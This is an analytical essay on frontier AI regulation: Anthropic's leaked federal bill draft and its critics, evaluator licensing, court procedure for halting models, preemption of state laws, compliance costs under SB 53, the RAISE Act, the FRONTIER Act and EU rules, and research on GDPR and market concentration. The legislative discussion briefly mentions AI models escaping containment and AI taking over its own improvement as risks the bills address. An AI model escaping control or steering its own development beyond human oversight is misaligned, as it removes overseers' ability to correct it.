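Companies pay the evaluator in both schemes, but a licence gives it more to lose than one client. Suppose it has five clients, each paying $10 million a year, and going easy on one of them carries a 25% chance of losing the licence. It would be risking an expected $12.5 million a year to keep a $10 million contract. Without the licence, it loses nothing by going easy unless other clients care about its reputation, and they may prefer a lenient evaluator.

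Hadfield and Clark's scheme would need a competent government to watch the regulators, and a company could try to capture that government too. Their academic proposal also doesn't bind Anthropic. But Anthropic cannot have overlooked the argument for licensing, since Clark, one of its founders, had made it in print.

### Stopping a model

The Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court to make a developer withdraw a model, and could not order the withdrawal itself. Its petition would need a detailed case separate from anything an evaluator had said. The court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public.

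Calvin, the Encode campaigner who had welcomed OpenAI's support for the Illinois audits, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". He pointed out that it didn't tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. This wording favours the developer, because judges take a statute's list of factors seriously and the draft listed only reasons to refuse Commerce's request. A sensible judge would still consider the harm, since Commerce could not win without proving an imminent risk of mass casualties or enormous damage.

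Cimino's defence was that the power to halt a model is substantial and the law should guard against its abuse. He agreed that "the bar can't be so high that the power never gets used". He compared the process to emergency action against dangerous workplaces and chemicals, where courts also have a role.

Mowshowitz replied that people can weigh ordinary workplace dangers against benefits, whereas some mistakes with frontier AI could be permanent. He added that the workplace safety law lets the government get a temporary order without first notifying the employer. He thinks the government should be able to take down a dangerous model and argue about it in court afterwards.

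Anthropic had recently experienced the abuse it feared. Earlier in 2026, an export-control directive from the administration led the company to take its Mythos and Fable 5 models offline for everyone. Anthropic responded that the government should block models only through a fair and transparent evaluation. Mowshowitz agreed that the government had acted in a "terrible ad hoc fashion", but he wanted it to have a formal power to act at once, followed by a quick legal challenge. Hashim quotes his judgement that Anthropic was "more afraid that the government might enforce rules against Anthropic" than that it might fail to enforce them against everyone.

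This is a plausible account of the motive, and it differs from the usual forms of capture. A company singled out by a hostile administration will want courts to check the executive, even if it would accept the same rules from officials it trusted. The public has an interest in that protection too, because an administration that can shut down one company's models at will can use the threat for other purposes. But the public also bears the risk of a model staying online during litigation.

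### State laws and future standards

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the draft would have overridden state rules on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting for frontier AI. These include California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. States would have kept their laws on child safety and civil rights. Cimino said they would also keep whistleblower laws and common-law liability, which lets people sue for harm without a specific statute.

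Hashim notes that the FRONTIER Act, the House bill whose audits OpenAI supports, treated state laws much the same way. Anthropic's draft went further by barring state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that this would probably make it harder to get a court order against a frontier model than it is under existing law. If he is right, the bill could have reduced the country's overall power to block models, even though it was meant to give the government a new power to do so.

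The draft is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's support for the Massachusetts proposal, which would require an evaluation every four months. A federal law that overrides state rules on outside evaluation would presumably cancel that requirement. An innocent explanation is that Anthropic wants state laws until a good federal one replaces them. But that holds only if the federal law is at least as strong, and self-certified evaluators are a poor substitute for the audits Illinois already requires.

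Cimino accepted that the preemption language was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it to make clear that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut a model down. He also said that some members of Congress would not vote for a safety bill unless it limited regulation somewhere. He is probably right, and any federal bill will have to deal with that. But a company that expects to bargain usually starts by asking for more than it will accept, and Mowshowitz thought Anthropic's choice of this draft as an opening position was a very bad sign.

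The draft did not let Commerce set standards for evaluators or decide what makes a model safe. With state laws overridden, only another act of Congress could have made the rules stricter. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, said a law that overrides state safety laws should at least create a federal system "that can evolve in time". Hashim found the omission indefensible because Clark himself had said AI might be able to improve itself without human help as early as the following year.

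An agency that can tighten standards can also loosen them, and the companies it regulates will encourage it to do so. Fixing the standards in a statute at least keeps them in public view, but the draft gained little from this because it contained so few standards.

Hashim also found that the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in places. It had good provisions on developers' security, and it covered models that escape containment and AI that automates AI research. Safety campaigners had been asking for such provisions, and a company that only wanted to weaken the law had no obvious reason to include them. Merchant (2026), in *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future*, called the draft "a bad joke". Merchant objected mainly to Anthropic writing its own law at all, so a better draft would not have resolved the objection.

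### Amodei's explanation

On 7 December, seven weeks after the leak, Amodei gave his own account, which EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) reported. He said that some congressional offices had asked for legislative language, and that his team had gone beyond the task and produced a complete document with preemption language that was too broad. He said he had not read the document, that Anthropic's position on regulation had not changed, and that he would join its lobbying in the coming months.

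Cimino had also said in October that the draft was a response to a request from policymakers, so the two accounts match on how it began. They are less consistent with the spokesperson's initial description of the draft as a faithful version of the June framework. Some of the difference may be due to ordinary confusion inside a company that has grown very quickly.

If Amodei didn't read the draft, it is poor evidence of his personal beliefs but still good evidence of what Anthropic asked for, because congressional staff would have worked from the text and not from his intentions. Critics also found faults besides the preemption language. Misunderstanding the company's position on state law would not explain why a drafter left out licences for evaluators or told the court to consider the harm to the developer.

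By then, Amodei had published a stronger proposal. In November, Amodei (2026) set out five elements for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier. He also wrote that Anthropic had already begun working with embedded evaluators, who were to have access similar to that of employees. Cimino had said in October that the ideas about pace were too new to turn into legal language, which is reasonable for ideas published in September. But that doesn't explain why the draft was lax about evaluators, which Anthropic had been thinking about for years.

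### Too much regulation, or too little?

Sacks and the safety campaigners could both be partly right. A company can favour rules that involve little change for it, such as a requirement to publish a safety policy it already has, and resist any rule that lets officials hold back its products. Anthropic's record fits this fairly well. It asked California in 2024 not to enforce safety rules before harm occurred, endorsed a disclosure law in 2025, and in 2026 drafted a federal bill whose power to block models would have been very hard to use. The public proposals of June and November 2026 go further, but it is unclear which of them Anthropic will put into a bill.

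There is little evidence so far that Anthropic wants an entry barrier. It praised SB 53's exemption for small companies, and its amendments to SB 1047 would have reduced the burden on everyone. Sacks still argues that safeguards for advanced systems could burden smaller companies and independent developers more than large ones. To support the charge, a critic would need to show that Anthropic lobbied for a lower coverage threshold or against an exemption.

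Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the most likely place to find such evidence. Some AI researchers already suspect that Anthropic's motive for accusing the Chinese company Alibaba of copying its models was to get Chinese open-weight models banned. The rules on shutting down a model could have a similar effect. Anthropic can switch off Claude, but a developer cannot recall weights it has released, so a strict shutdown duty would amount to a ban on open release. Someone who sincerely feared dangerous models and a company that wanted to get rid of cheap competition would both want this duty, but only the company would have a reason to apply it to open models too weak to be dangerous.

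There is more evidence of steering. Anthropic was circulating its draft while a stronger federal bill was before Congress and, according to Hashim, stronger state laws were imminent. A mild federal law that cancelled those state laws would have benefited the company greatly. It would help to know how Anthropic's lobbyists presented the draft to the offices that received it. They were steering if they presented it as a replacement for the FRONTIER Act, but if they offered it as a source of provisions on security and containment that the other bill lacked, it looks more like the technical help that Amodei describes. The revised draft will also help to answer the question, especially if it shows whether evaluators need a licence, because Anthropic has so far promised to fix the preemption language and been vaguer about the rest.

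A company's response to two changes could similarly help distinguish fear of a hostile government from ordinary self-interest. Congress could let Commerce suspend a model immediately, with the suspension lapsing after a week or two unless a judge extended it. It could also have a body that the president does not control license evaluators. A company worried mainly about political abuse should welcome both changes, while one that wanted to avoid interruptions to its business would still object to the suspension, however well the law guarded against abuse.

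The case for Anthropic's sincerity rests mostly on what it has done to its own disadvantage. It supported the Massachusetts proposal when its main competitors did not, and it let in outside evaluators before any law required it. Amodei says the company has also given up revenue and parts of its commercial lead for its mission, though outsiders can't easily check how much.

As with OpenAI, the terms of any speed limit that Anthropic accepts would be a better test than any of these. A limit on how fast every company may improve its models tends to keep companies in their current order, which benefits whoever is ahead. A limit on how capable a model may become before it passes certain safety tests stops the leader first and lets competitors catch up. A leading company that asked for the second kind, with an enforcer it did not choose, would be giving up something valuable. Amodei has promised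 to lobby in person, which should at least make it easier to tell which kind he wants.

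## Which companies the AI laws bind and what compliance costs

A start-up that builds its product on Claude or ChatGPT has no duties under California's SB 53, and neither does one that trains a modest model of its own. The law applies to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) to train a model. Most of its duties apply only if the developer and its affiliates also have annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act has the same two thresholds, after amendments dropped an earlier test based on training costs. These thresholds make both laws much weaker barriers to entry than they could have been.

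The European Union's rules for general-purpose models have no revenue threshold and cover more companies. The FRONTIER Act, the House bill whose audits OpenAI supports, had three tiers when it was introduced in July 2026.

| Law | Who is covered | Main duties | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework, report on each new model, report serious incidents (normally within 15 days) | $1 million per violation, for large developers only |
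| RAISE Act (New York) | The same | Similar, with incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | All providers, with stricter duties normally starting at 10²⁵ operations | Document the model, respect copyright, summarise the training data; above the threshold, also test the model, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
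| FRONTIER Act (July 2026 bill) | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, in three tiers | Reports for all, a framework and yearly audits for large developers, continuous outside assessment for the largest | $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for defying an emergency order |

Illinois's SB 315 is closely related to the California and New York laws. Unlike them, it makes developers hire third-party auditors, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

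The American thresholds cover only a handful of companies. In *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), Tech Times expected the audits in an earlier draft of the federal bill to apply to OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon easily exceed the revenue thresholds, so whether they are covered depends on how much computing power they have used for a single model.

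Under SB 53, a smaller company that trains a frontier model must still publish a report on each new model and notify the state of serious incidents, but the fines apply only to large developers.

### The tiers in the July bill

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) starts with the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Any developer above it would have to publish a report on each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

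The second tier covers developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous three years. They would also have to publish a safety framework, follow it, pay for a yearly independent audit, and register with a new official in the Commerce Department. The top tier starts at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending over the same period. These developers would also have to retain a licensed verification organisation, which would report on them at least every six months.

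The heaviest duties therefore fall on the biggest companies, which is the reverse of an entry barrier. But the second tier covers smaller companies than the June draft did. That draft's binding requirements applied to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The July figure averages about $17 million a year. A laboratory that had raised billions of dollars but had only just begun selling would have been exempt from the June requirements but subject to the July ones.

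A critic looking for an entry barrier should start with that change, because leading laboratories have most reason to fear well-funded newcomers. The change also has a good safety justification, since a model's danger doesn't depend on its sales. If anything, the July bill still relies too much on revenue. A laboratory that had spent $5 billion and sold nothing would stay in the bottom tier, with no duty to write a framework or hire an auditor.

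The bill's deadlines are also harder on newcomers. Companies that already qualified when the bill became law would have a year to publish a framework, arrange an audit and register. A company that qualified later might have only 90 days, after which it could not develop or operate a frontier model without registering. The bill measures revenue and spending every month, so a newcomer could see the deadline coming, but there is no obvious reason to give established companies longer.

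The daily fines also apply to every frontier developer, however small. A start-up that published a model report 30 days late could owe up to $30 million under the July bill, but no fine under SB 53. A court would probably impose much less, but investors have to consider the maximum.

### Which state laws the federal bill would override

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published the June draft as the Great American AI Act. It would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). States could still have regulated how people use AI.

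Readers disagreed about whether this covered the state frontier laws. DLA Piper thought it could override all three, while Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that it would leave them in place. Rep. Lori Trahan's office promised "a single standard backed by multiple enforcers" in its *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026), which supports DLA Piper's reading. Charlie Bullock, the LawAI researcher who later criticised Anthropic's draft, called the June draft the best federal framework proposed so far. But in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), he judged that it would do more harm than good as written, because it displaced so much state law.

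The July bill was narrower. It would have barred states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers covering transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The summary lists SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as examples of laws the clause targeted. States would have kept their general laws, their protections for children and their rules on how businesses use AI. The bill went to two House committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

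Trahan released a summary of a revised version on 19 November, according to Targeted News Service. The revision drops the override. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that none of the three leading frontier bills in Congress, including the revised one, would preempt stronger state laws. They call this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". California could therefore keep SB 53 and add to it.

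The revised bill keeps the Commerce regulator, the verification organisations and the power to block dangerous models, but sets no binding federal safety standards. If it became law, large developers would have to comply with both it and any stricter state law, which is roughly what OpenAI and Anthropic had spent the year trying to avoid. The bill may still change, because Obernolte has not formally joined it and Republicans could ask for it to override state laws in return for their votes.

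*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes the administration's own system as de facto licensing of AI models. By mid-October the administration had not published the framework, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered. A White House body called the SI Force has since told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, according to Hashim and colleagues. A start-up can work out whether it has used 10²⁶ operations, but not whether it meets an unpublished threshold. Of all the American rules, this system could most easily give a favoured company an advantage without anyone noticing, though nobody has shown that it has.

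### Estimates of the cost

The best-known estimates of the cost of AI regulation concern a different part of the EU's AI Act, the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring software. The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment estimated that compliance for a typical high-risk system, worth about €170,000, would cost €6,000 to €7,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 to verify compliance. Researchers calculated these figures by listing the tasks the law would require, estimating how many hours each would take, and multiplying the hours by wages.

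The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that usually opposes heavy regulation of technology, used some of the same research that year and reached much larger figures. It estimated that the act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years, and that a small business with one high-risk system could pay up to €400,000. Most of that was for a quality-management system, which the think tank assumed the business would have to build from scratch. The researchers objected that the €31 billion estimate was reached by applying a cost meant for high-risk systems to AI spending in general.

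Neither set of figures is much help in estimating the cost of frontier laws, because a hiring tool needs documentation and bias checks, whereas a frontier developer has to find out whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon. The dispute is still a useful warning, since two groups using much the same research got very different answers because they made different assumptions about what companies already had in place. Large AI developers had published safety policies before SB 53 required them, so the law added less to their costs than it would for a company without such policies.

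If a safety framework, the staff to maintain it, incident reporting and a yearly audit cost every company $10 million a year, smaller companies would bear a heavier burden relative to their size. The $10 million figure is assumed for illustration.

| Company | Annual revenue | $10 million as a share of revenue | Position under SB 53's revenue threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading laboratory | $40 billion | 0.025% | Above |
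| Company just over the threshold | $550 million | 1.8% | Above |
| Start-up | $50 million | 20% | Below |

The company just over the threshold pays about 73 times as large a share of its revenue as the leader does. That is unfair in a sense, but unlikely to put the company out of business. At a 30% profit margin, its yearly profit would fall from $165 million to $155 million. At the same margin, the start-up would lose $10 million of its $15 million profit if the law covered it, so the exemption matters a great deal to it.

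Many AI developers make no profit, so their revenue is a poor measure of what they can afford. A company at the bottom of the July bill's second tier would have revenue of about $17 million a year and AI spending of about $333 million. The same $10 million would be 60% of its revenue but 3% of its AI spending. Investors willing to provide $333 million could probably provide another $10 million, although they might prefer that the company spend it on engineers.

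Large developers would also pay a registration fee under the July bill. The June draft gave the government a similar power to charge them, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. The July text requires the fees to cover the cost of running the register but leaves open how to divide them among developers. If every company paid the same amount, the fee would be another fixed cost, though probably a small one.

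Having a model suspended could cost a leading laboratory far more than any of this. Under the July bill, the Secretary of Commerce could restrict a model for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk. If the model earned half the revenue of the $40 billion laboratory, a 45-day suspension would cost about $2.5 billion. A 1% chance of suspension each year would therefore mean an expected annual loss of about $25 million, more than twice the assumed cost of all the paperwork. So a laboratory's position on this power should be more revealing than its position on safety frameworks.

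### Could the laws still burden exempt companies?

David Sacks, who accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, has warned that a threshold set in computing power will cover more companies as computing gets cheaper. He is right that the number will rise. If a training run of 10²⁶ operations costs $100 million today and the price halves every two years, the same run would cost $12.5 million in six years, which many start-ups could afford.

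How much this matters depends on what other conditions a company must meet before the law's main duties apply. Under SB 53, the start-up would have to report on its models and on serious incidents, but it would not need a safety framework until its revenue passed $500 million. Under the July bill, it would not need one until it had spent $1 billion on AI development. Cheaper computing makes a company less likely to pass either threshold by accident. Sacks's warning applies better to the EU, where the computing threshold is ten times lower and no revenue test protects small companies from the stricter duties.

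All three laws also provide for updates. The European Commission can adjust its threshold as technology improves. California's technology department must recommend changes to the state's definitions every year from 2027, although only the legislature can make them. The July bill would require the federal regulator to review its thresholds at least every two years and raise them if necessary, taking into account more efficient hardware and algorithms.

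But the federal regulator could not lower the thresholds. If better algorithms let a company build a dangerous model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the regulator could not cover that company until Congress acted. This limit is a weakness for safety, but it is also some evidence against the entry-barrier theory, because a company hoping to use the law against small competitors would want a regulator that could extend it to them.

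Customers and investors could impose similar duties on exempt companies by contract, and none of the frontier laws prevents this. A bank might refuse to buy from a start-up that had no safety framework, or an investor might want the start-up to prepare for the law years before it reached the threshold. Business customers already demand security certificates from software suppliers even when no law requires them.

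The AI laws also help small companies. The EU requires model providers to give information to businesses that build on their models, and the frameworks that large developers must publish can serve as free templates. It is hard to say whether this help makes up for the demands of customers without seeing the contracts.

It is unclear whether a company that adapts somebody else's model counts as a frontier developer. The July bill classifies a model by adding the computing power used in the original training run to that used in any later modification that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model", and SB 53 has similar wording. A start-up might download an open frontier model and spend $50,000 adapting it to legal work. On one reading, the computing power used by the original developer would count toward the start-up's total and make it a frontier developer. Legislators probably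 didn't intend this. The European Commission's guidelines deal with the problem by treating a company as the provider of a modified model only if the modification used more than about a third of the original computing power.

Companies that release their models' weights have a stronger objection, because they cannot control what people do with the copies. The July text makes some allowance for this by requiring cybersecurity only for weights that are not public and excluding harm to which the model did not materially contribute. But if somebody removed the safeguards from a downloaded model and used it to make a weapon, the model would have contributed, so the developer would have to consider that possibility before release. The bill gives the release of weights as an example of a change that can require a new risk assessment.

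An emergency order would be worse for such a developer, which cannot recall those copies. According to the summary from Trahan's office, an order would restrict the developer's own development, deployment or use of a model, so ending the downloads might be enough to comply. With fines of up to $10 million a day, a developer would want Congress to make that explicit. EU law exempts open models from some paperwork unless they exceed the systemic-risk threshold. In each case the burden falls on large open models, such as those Meta has released, and small developers would be affected mainly if large companies stopped releasing models for them to build on.

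The last objection is that the costs of complying with several states' laws add up. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that states have kept passing AI laws despite the Trump administration's efforts to remove regulation. But most of the work required by the existing frontier laws overlaps. A company that reports every serious incident within New York's 72 hours will usually meet California's 15-day deadline too. Suppose that complying with each of three state laws would cost $6 million a year on its own, and that $5 million of that work is the same for all three. Complying with all of them would then cost $8 million a year, compared with $18 million if none of the work overlapped.

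California's law also lets the state accept a federal incident report in place of a state one, if the federal standard is at least roughly as strict. The July bill would have let state attorneys general receive developers' reports to the federal regulator. Such arrangements remove most of the duplication without cancelling any state's law. They would not help if states began to require different tests, as Massachusetts might with its assessments every four months. Even then, the cost would fall on companies large enough to exceed the thresholds, so those companies would have a reason to want preemption, but start-ups would have only a weak one.

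### Europe's code of practice

The EU's AI Act states the duties of general-purpose model providers in broad terms and leaves much of the detail to a code of practice. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting between autumn 2024 and July 2025. About a thousand participants contributed, including AI companies, academics, copyright holders and campaign groups. Model providers also had their own workshops with the experts. Birhane and colleagues believe the companies weakened the code, but others dispute this.

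The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter, by far the most demanding, applies only to companies whose models exceed the systemic-risk threshold. Signing the code is voluntary, but the duties in the act are mandatory. Signatories can show that they comply with the act by following the code, while other companies have to show compliance another way and can expect more questions from the Commission. Signing probably helps small providers most, because they would otherwise have to pay lawyers to work out what the act requires.

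OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI in the summer of 2025, as did the much smaller European companies Mistral and Aleph Alpha. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act".

Meta, one of the largest companies the code affected, didn't sign it, while Mistral, one of the smallest, did. If the code were an entry barrier, we would expect the opposite. Mistral's signature doesn't show that it liked the rules, since its chief executive had joined an appeal that same month to delay much of the act for two years. Mistral had to obey the act either way, and signing the code made compliance easier.

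The safety chapter gives more support to the complaint that the companies' involvement weakened the rules. It generally requires outside evaluators to test a model, but a developer can go without them if the model is as safe as one that has already passed, or if the developer searches and finds nobody qualified. Both exceptions are reasonable while competent evaluators are scarce. But the developer is the first to judge whether it needs outside scrutiny, and the largest developers can use the exceptions as well as the smallest.

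## How Europe's privacy law changed competition

The AI laws are too new for anyone to have measured their effect on competition. The best available substitute for that evidence is research on GDPR, the EU's privacy law, which economists have studied more closely than any other technology rule. In the weeks after it took effect, websites dropped many of their smaller suppliers and mostly kept Google. Investors also backed fewer young European companies. But much of the measured rise in concentration had disappeared by the end of the year, and it is hard to tell how much of the remaining increase the law caused.

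### What the law requires

The EU adopted GDPR in April 2016 and began enforcing it on 25 May 2018. It covers almost any information that can be tied to a person, including the identifiers in cookies, the small files that let a website recognise a returning browser. A company needs a legal ground to use such data, and regulators consider consent the most suitable one for tracking and advertising on websites. Users have to opt in, and the consent request must list the purposes and every outside company that will receive the data. Companies must also collect no more than they need and let people see, correct, delete and move their data. The law applies to companies that target people in the EU, wherever those companies are based. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

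Companies that people already use every day can get consent more easily. Someone who searches with Google, watches YouTube and checks Google Maps can agree once to terms that cover all three. An advertising company the person has never heard of depends on each website to ask on its behalf. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025), a legal overview, argues that the law gives companies that deal directly with consumers an advantage over third-party advertising firms.

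A website can also be jointly liable if an outside company misuses its visitors' data, so sharing data is riskier than keeping it in-house. A website that has to share data may prefer a partner with a large legal department.

### Websites drop their suppliers

A typical news site uses outside companies, or vendors, to sell its advertising, count its visitors and play its videos. A visitor's browser contacts these vendors when a page loads, so researchers can see which ones the site uses.

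Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, scanned more than 27,000 popular websites 14 times between May and December 2018, through a connection that appeared to be in France. Within a week of the law's deadline, the average number of vendors per site fell by 15%, from 14.5 to 12.4. Three-quarters of the fall came within about two days.

Websites were much more willing to drop small vendors than large ones. When a site that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's dropped only one, it kept Google's 98.9% of the time. In the same situation with social media vendors, sites kept Facebook 87.2% of the time. Concentration rose by 17% on the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the vendors' market shares. Without Google and Facebook, concentration would have fallen by 6%.

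In *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022) followed about 110,000 websites over a longer period. They also found that Google's share rose, but by far less.

| | Johnson and colleagues | Peukert and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | May to December 2018, with one scan before the deadline | May 2017 to November 2018 |
| Apparent location of the visitor | France | California |
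| Immediate fall in vendor use | 15% | 7.6% for EU sites with EU audiences |
| Google's share of all links between sites and vendors | Up from 28.8% to 31.9% | Up about 0.3 points, from 29.7% |
| Rise in the concentration index | 17% | 1.7% |

The two indexes aren't directly comparable, because the first counts Google's services as separate vendors and the second combines them. But Google's overall share also rose about ten times as much in the first data set. One likely reason is that some websites changed their pages only for European visitors, and those changes wouldn't show up on a computer in California. The larger figure was also measured a week after the deadline, when the effect was at its peak.

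Both research teams compared the same websites before and after the deadline, so anything else that changed at the time could distort their results. Neither had a good control group. Websites outside Europe with no European audience were the obvious candidates, but they cut their requests to outside vendors too, by 2.2%, although the law did not apply to them. Subtracting that from the 7.6% drop would leave 5.4 percentage points, which would understate the law's effect if those sites were also reacting to GDPR.

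The timing is still persuasive evidence that the law caused the change, because few other causes would make thousands of websites drop vendors in the same two days. Peukert and colleagues also checked whether the Cambridge Analytica scandal, over the misuse of Facebook users' data, could explain the change. Requests to Facebook's servers fell when the scandal broke in March 2018, but fell much more when the law took effect. Piracy websites, which have little reason to obey privacy law, showed no significant change.

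### How long it lasted

By the end of 2018, the average site in Johnson and colleagues' sample used as many vendors as before, and overall concentration had returned to its old level. The main exception was advertising, where sites still used 6.3% fewer vendors and the market was still 6.3% more concentrated.

The recovery was less complete than it may look, because vendor use had grown by about 6% in the year before the deadline and at that rate would have reached about 15 vendors per site by December without the law. Peukert and colleagues found a more lasting fall in the use of vendors that set cookies, at least among sites subject to the law, which is a gain for privacy.

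Weak enforcement may also explain the recovery. Regulators issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020, so websites that had dropped vendors as a precaution could see that nobody had punished the sites that kept them. The studies of 2018 therefore measure what happened when companies feared a law that regulators were not yet enforcing. Strict enforcement might have made the concentration last, or it might have hurt Google and Facebook more than anyone else.

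The evidence on consent has the same problem. Johnson and colleagues found that concentration rose by about as much on sites without consent software as on sites with it, and concluded that websites' choices, rather than visitors', drove the rise. But most sites that asked for consent in 2018 did not ask properly. They often contacted vendors before the visitor had answered, and in a survey of 1,000 popular sites, none listed its vendors on the first screen. So the result is weak evidence of what would happen if websites followed the consent rules.

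The market for consent software, which the law helped to create, became more competitive. *Privacy Policies and Consent Management Platforms* (2024) reports that before GDPR, Iubenda supplied more than 40% of the European sites in the study's sample that used such software. Cookiebot and OneTrust then entered and quickly eroded its lead. Google launched its own product in 2020 but had only about 7% of these sites by the end of the study.

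### Did a third of all apps disappear?

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) gives the most dramatic estimate. It tracks 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019 and concludes that GDPR drove out about a third of the apps then available. Departures rose from around 100,000 a quarter to 600,000 in the quarter when the law took effect. The number of new apps fell by 47%.

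The apps that left had only about 3% of total usage, so few people would have missed them. The fall in new apps matters more, because developers can't predict which apps will succeed. The number of new apps that went on to reach 100,000 installations fell by 40%, nearly as much as the number of new apps overall. The economists calculated from this that the law would eventually reduce the benefit consumers got from apps by about a third, leaving aside the value of better privacy. They assumed that GDPR caused the whole fall in new apps.

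Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) offered a simpler explanation for the apps' disappearance: Google had removed them itself. In December 2017 Google announced that apps would have to support newer versions of Android, and then began its first large purge of outdated apps. Google's store lost 116,654 apps in one day in late March 2018 and another half a million by the end of April, all before the law took effect. Apple, which had always cleared out old apps, saw no similar drop.

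Janßen and colleagues tried to compare Europe with other places. Within a year of GDPR, 42% of the apps made by EU developers had left Google's app store. For six other countries, including Japan and India, the figure ranged from 38% to 50%. The economists took this as a sign that GDPR affected developers everywhere, but a worldwide purge by Google would produce the same pattern.

Their survey of 650 German developers is better evidence that the law drove out at least some apps. One in seven said they had withdrawn an app because of the law's requirements and costs, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch one. Apps that asked for sensitive information were about twice as likely to leave within a quarter as other apps, although Google was also removing apps for privacy violations during this period.

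The Oxford critique is convincing about app departures but less so about new apps. The number of new apps also fell by about half in Apple's store, which Google's purge can't explain. But the decline had started on both platforms before May 2018, either because developers saw the law coming or because the app business was maturing.

Neither side measured whether large app companies gained. A separate study of trackers in British Android apps, *Before and after GDPR* (2021), found no large change in how apps shared data with outside companies. Google and Facebook dominated tracking in these apps before and after the law.

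### Fewer investments in young companies

Start-ups depend on venture capital, so a fall in investment may be the earliest sign that a rule is keeping out future competitors. Jia, Jin and Wagman compared venture deals in the EU with those in the United States from 2014 to 2019. After GDPR took effect, the number of monthly deals in the EU fell by 26% relative to the United States.

The fall in investment is consistent with the law burdening newcomers that use personal data. INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021) reports that investment fell by about 31% for companies that relied more on data and 30% for those up to three years old. Deals by foreign investors fell by 22%, compared with 12% for investors from the start-up's own country, perhaps because foreign investors knew less about how European regulators would behave.

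This design has the comparison group that the website studies lacked, but it works only if European and American investment would have moved together without the law. An American boom in 2018 would have looked like a European decline. Comparing Europe with countries other than the United States gave similar results, which makes that explanation less likely.

The method also exaggerates Europe's loss if investors moved money from Europe to the United States. Suppose each has 100 deals a month and ten deals move. Europe has lost 10% of its deals, but its total has fallen 18% relative to America's because it now has 90 deals to America's 110.

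The effect was largest in the first six months, and part of it lasted into 2019, when the data end. A follow-up paper, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025), added a third comparison, between industries that rely heavily on data and those that don't. This removes the effect of any shock that hit all European industries equally, such as a general loss of confidence in Europe. Financing rounds with American investors and no EU participants still fell by 19% in the data-reliant industries. This is the strongest evidence so far that GDPR itself discouraged investment, though it covers only one kind of deal and its data also end in 2019.

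### What later research adds

Studies of company accounts consistently find that small firms did worse, but the size of the effect is uncertain. *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (2022) estimated that companies exposed to the law lost 8% of their profits on average, and that small technology companies lost almost twice that, while large ones were relatively unaffected. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2024 paper by Frey and Presidente, which estimated that technology firms' profits fell by only 2.1%. It also cites Demirer and co-authors, who found that companies stored 26% less data. Because data is a small part of most companies' costs, their total costs rose by 0.1% to 0.6%.

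Yang (2025), in *Data rule hanging over platform competition*, reached the opposite conclusion about social media. Yang used other markets to estimate what would have happened without GDPR, and found that the law made the EU's social media market significantly less concentrated between 2015 and 2020, but that the effect faded afterwards. That period begins three years before the law took effect, so the result depends on companies having reacted to the drafts. The drop in concentration could also have come from a new competitor that happened to grow faster in Europe than elsewhere.

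Both results could be right, because advertising vendors and social networks operate in different markets. A website can quickly replace a small advertising vendor with Google, but a privacy law gives users no reason to move from a small social network to Facebook.

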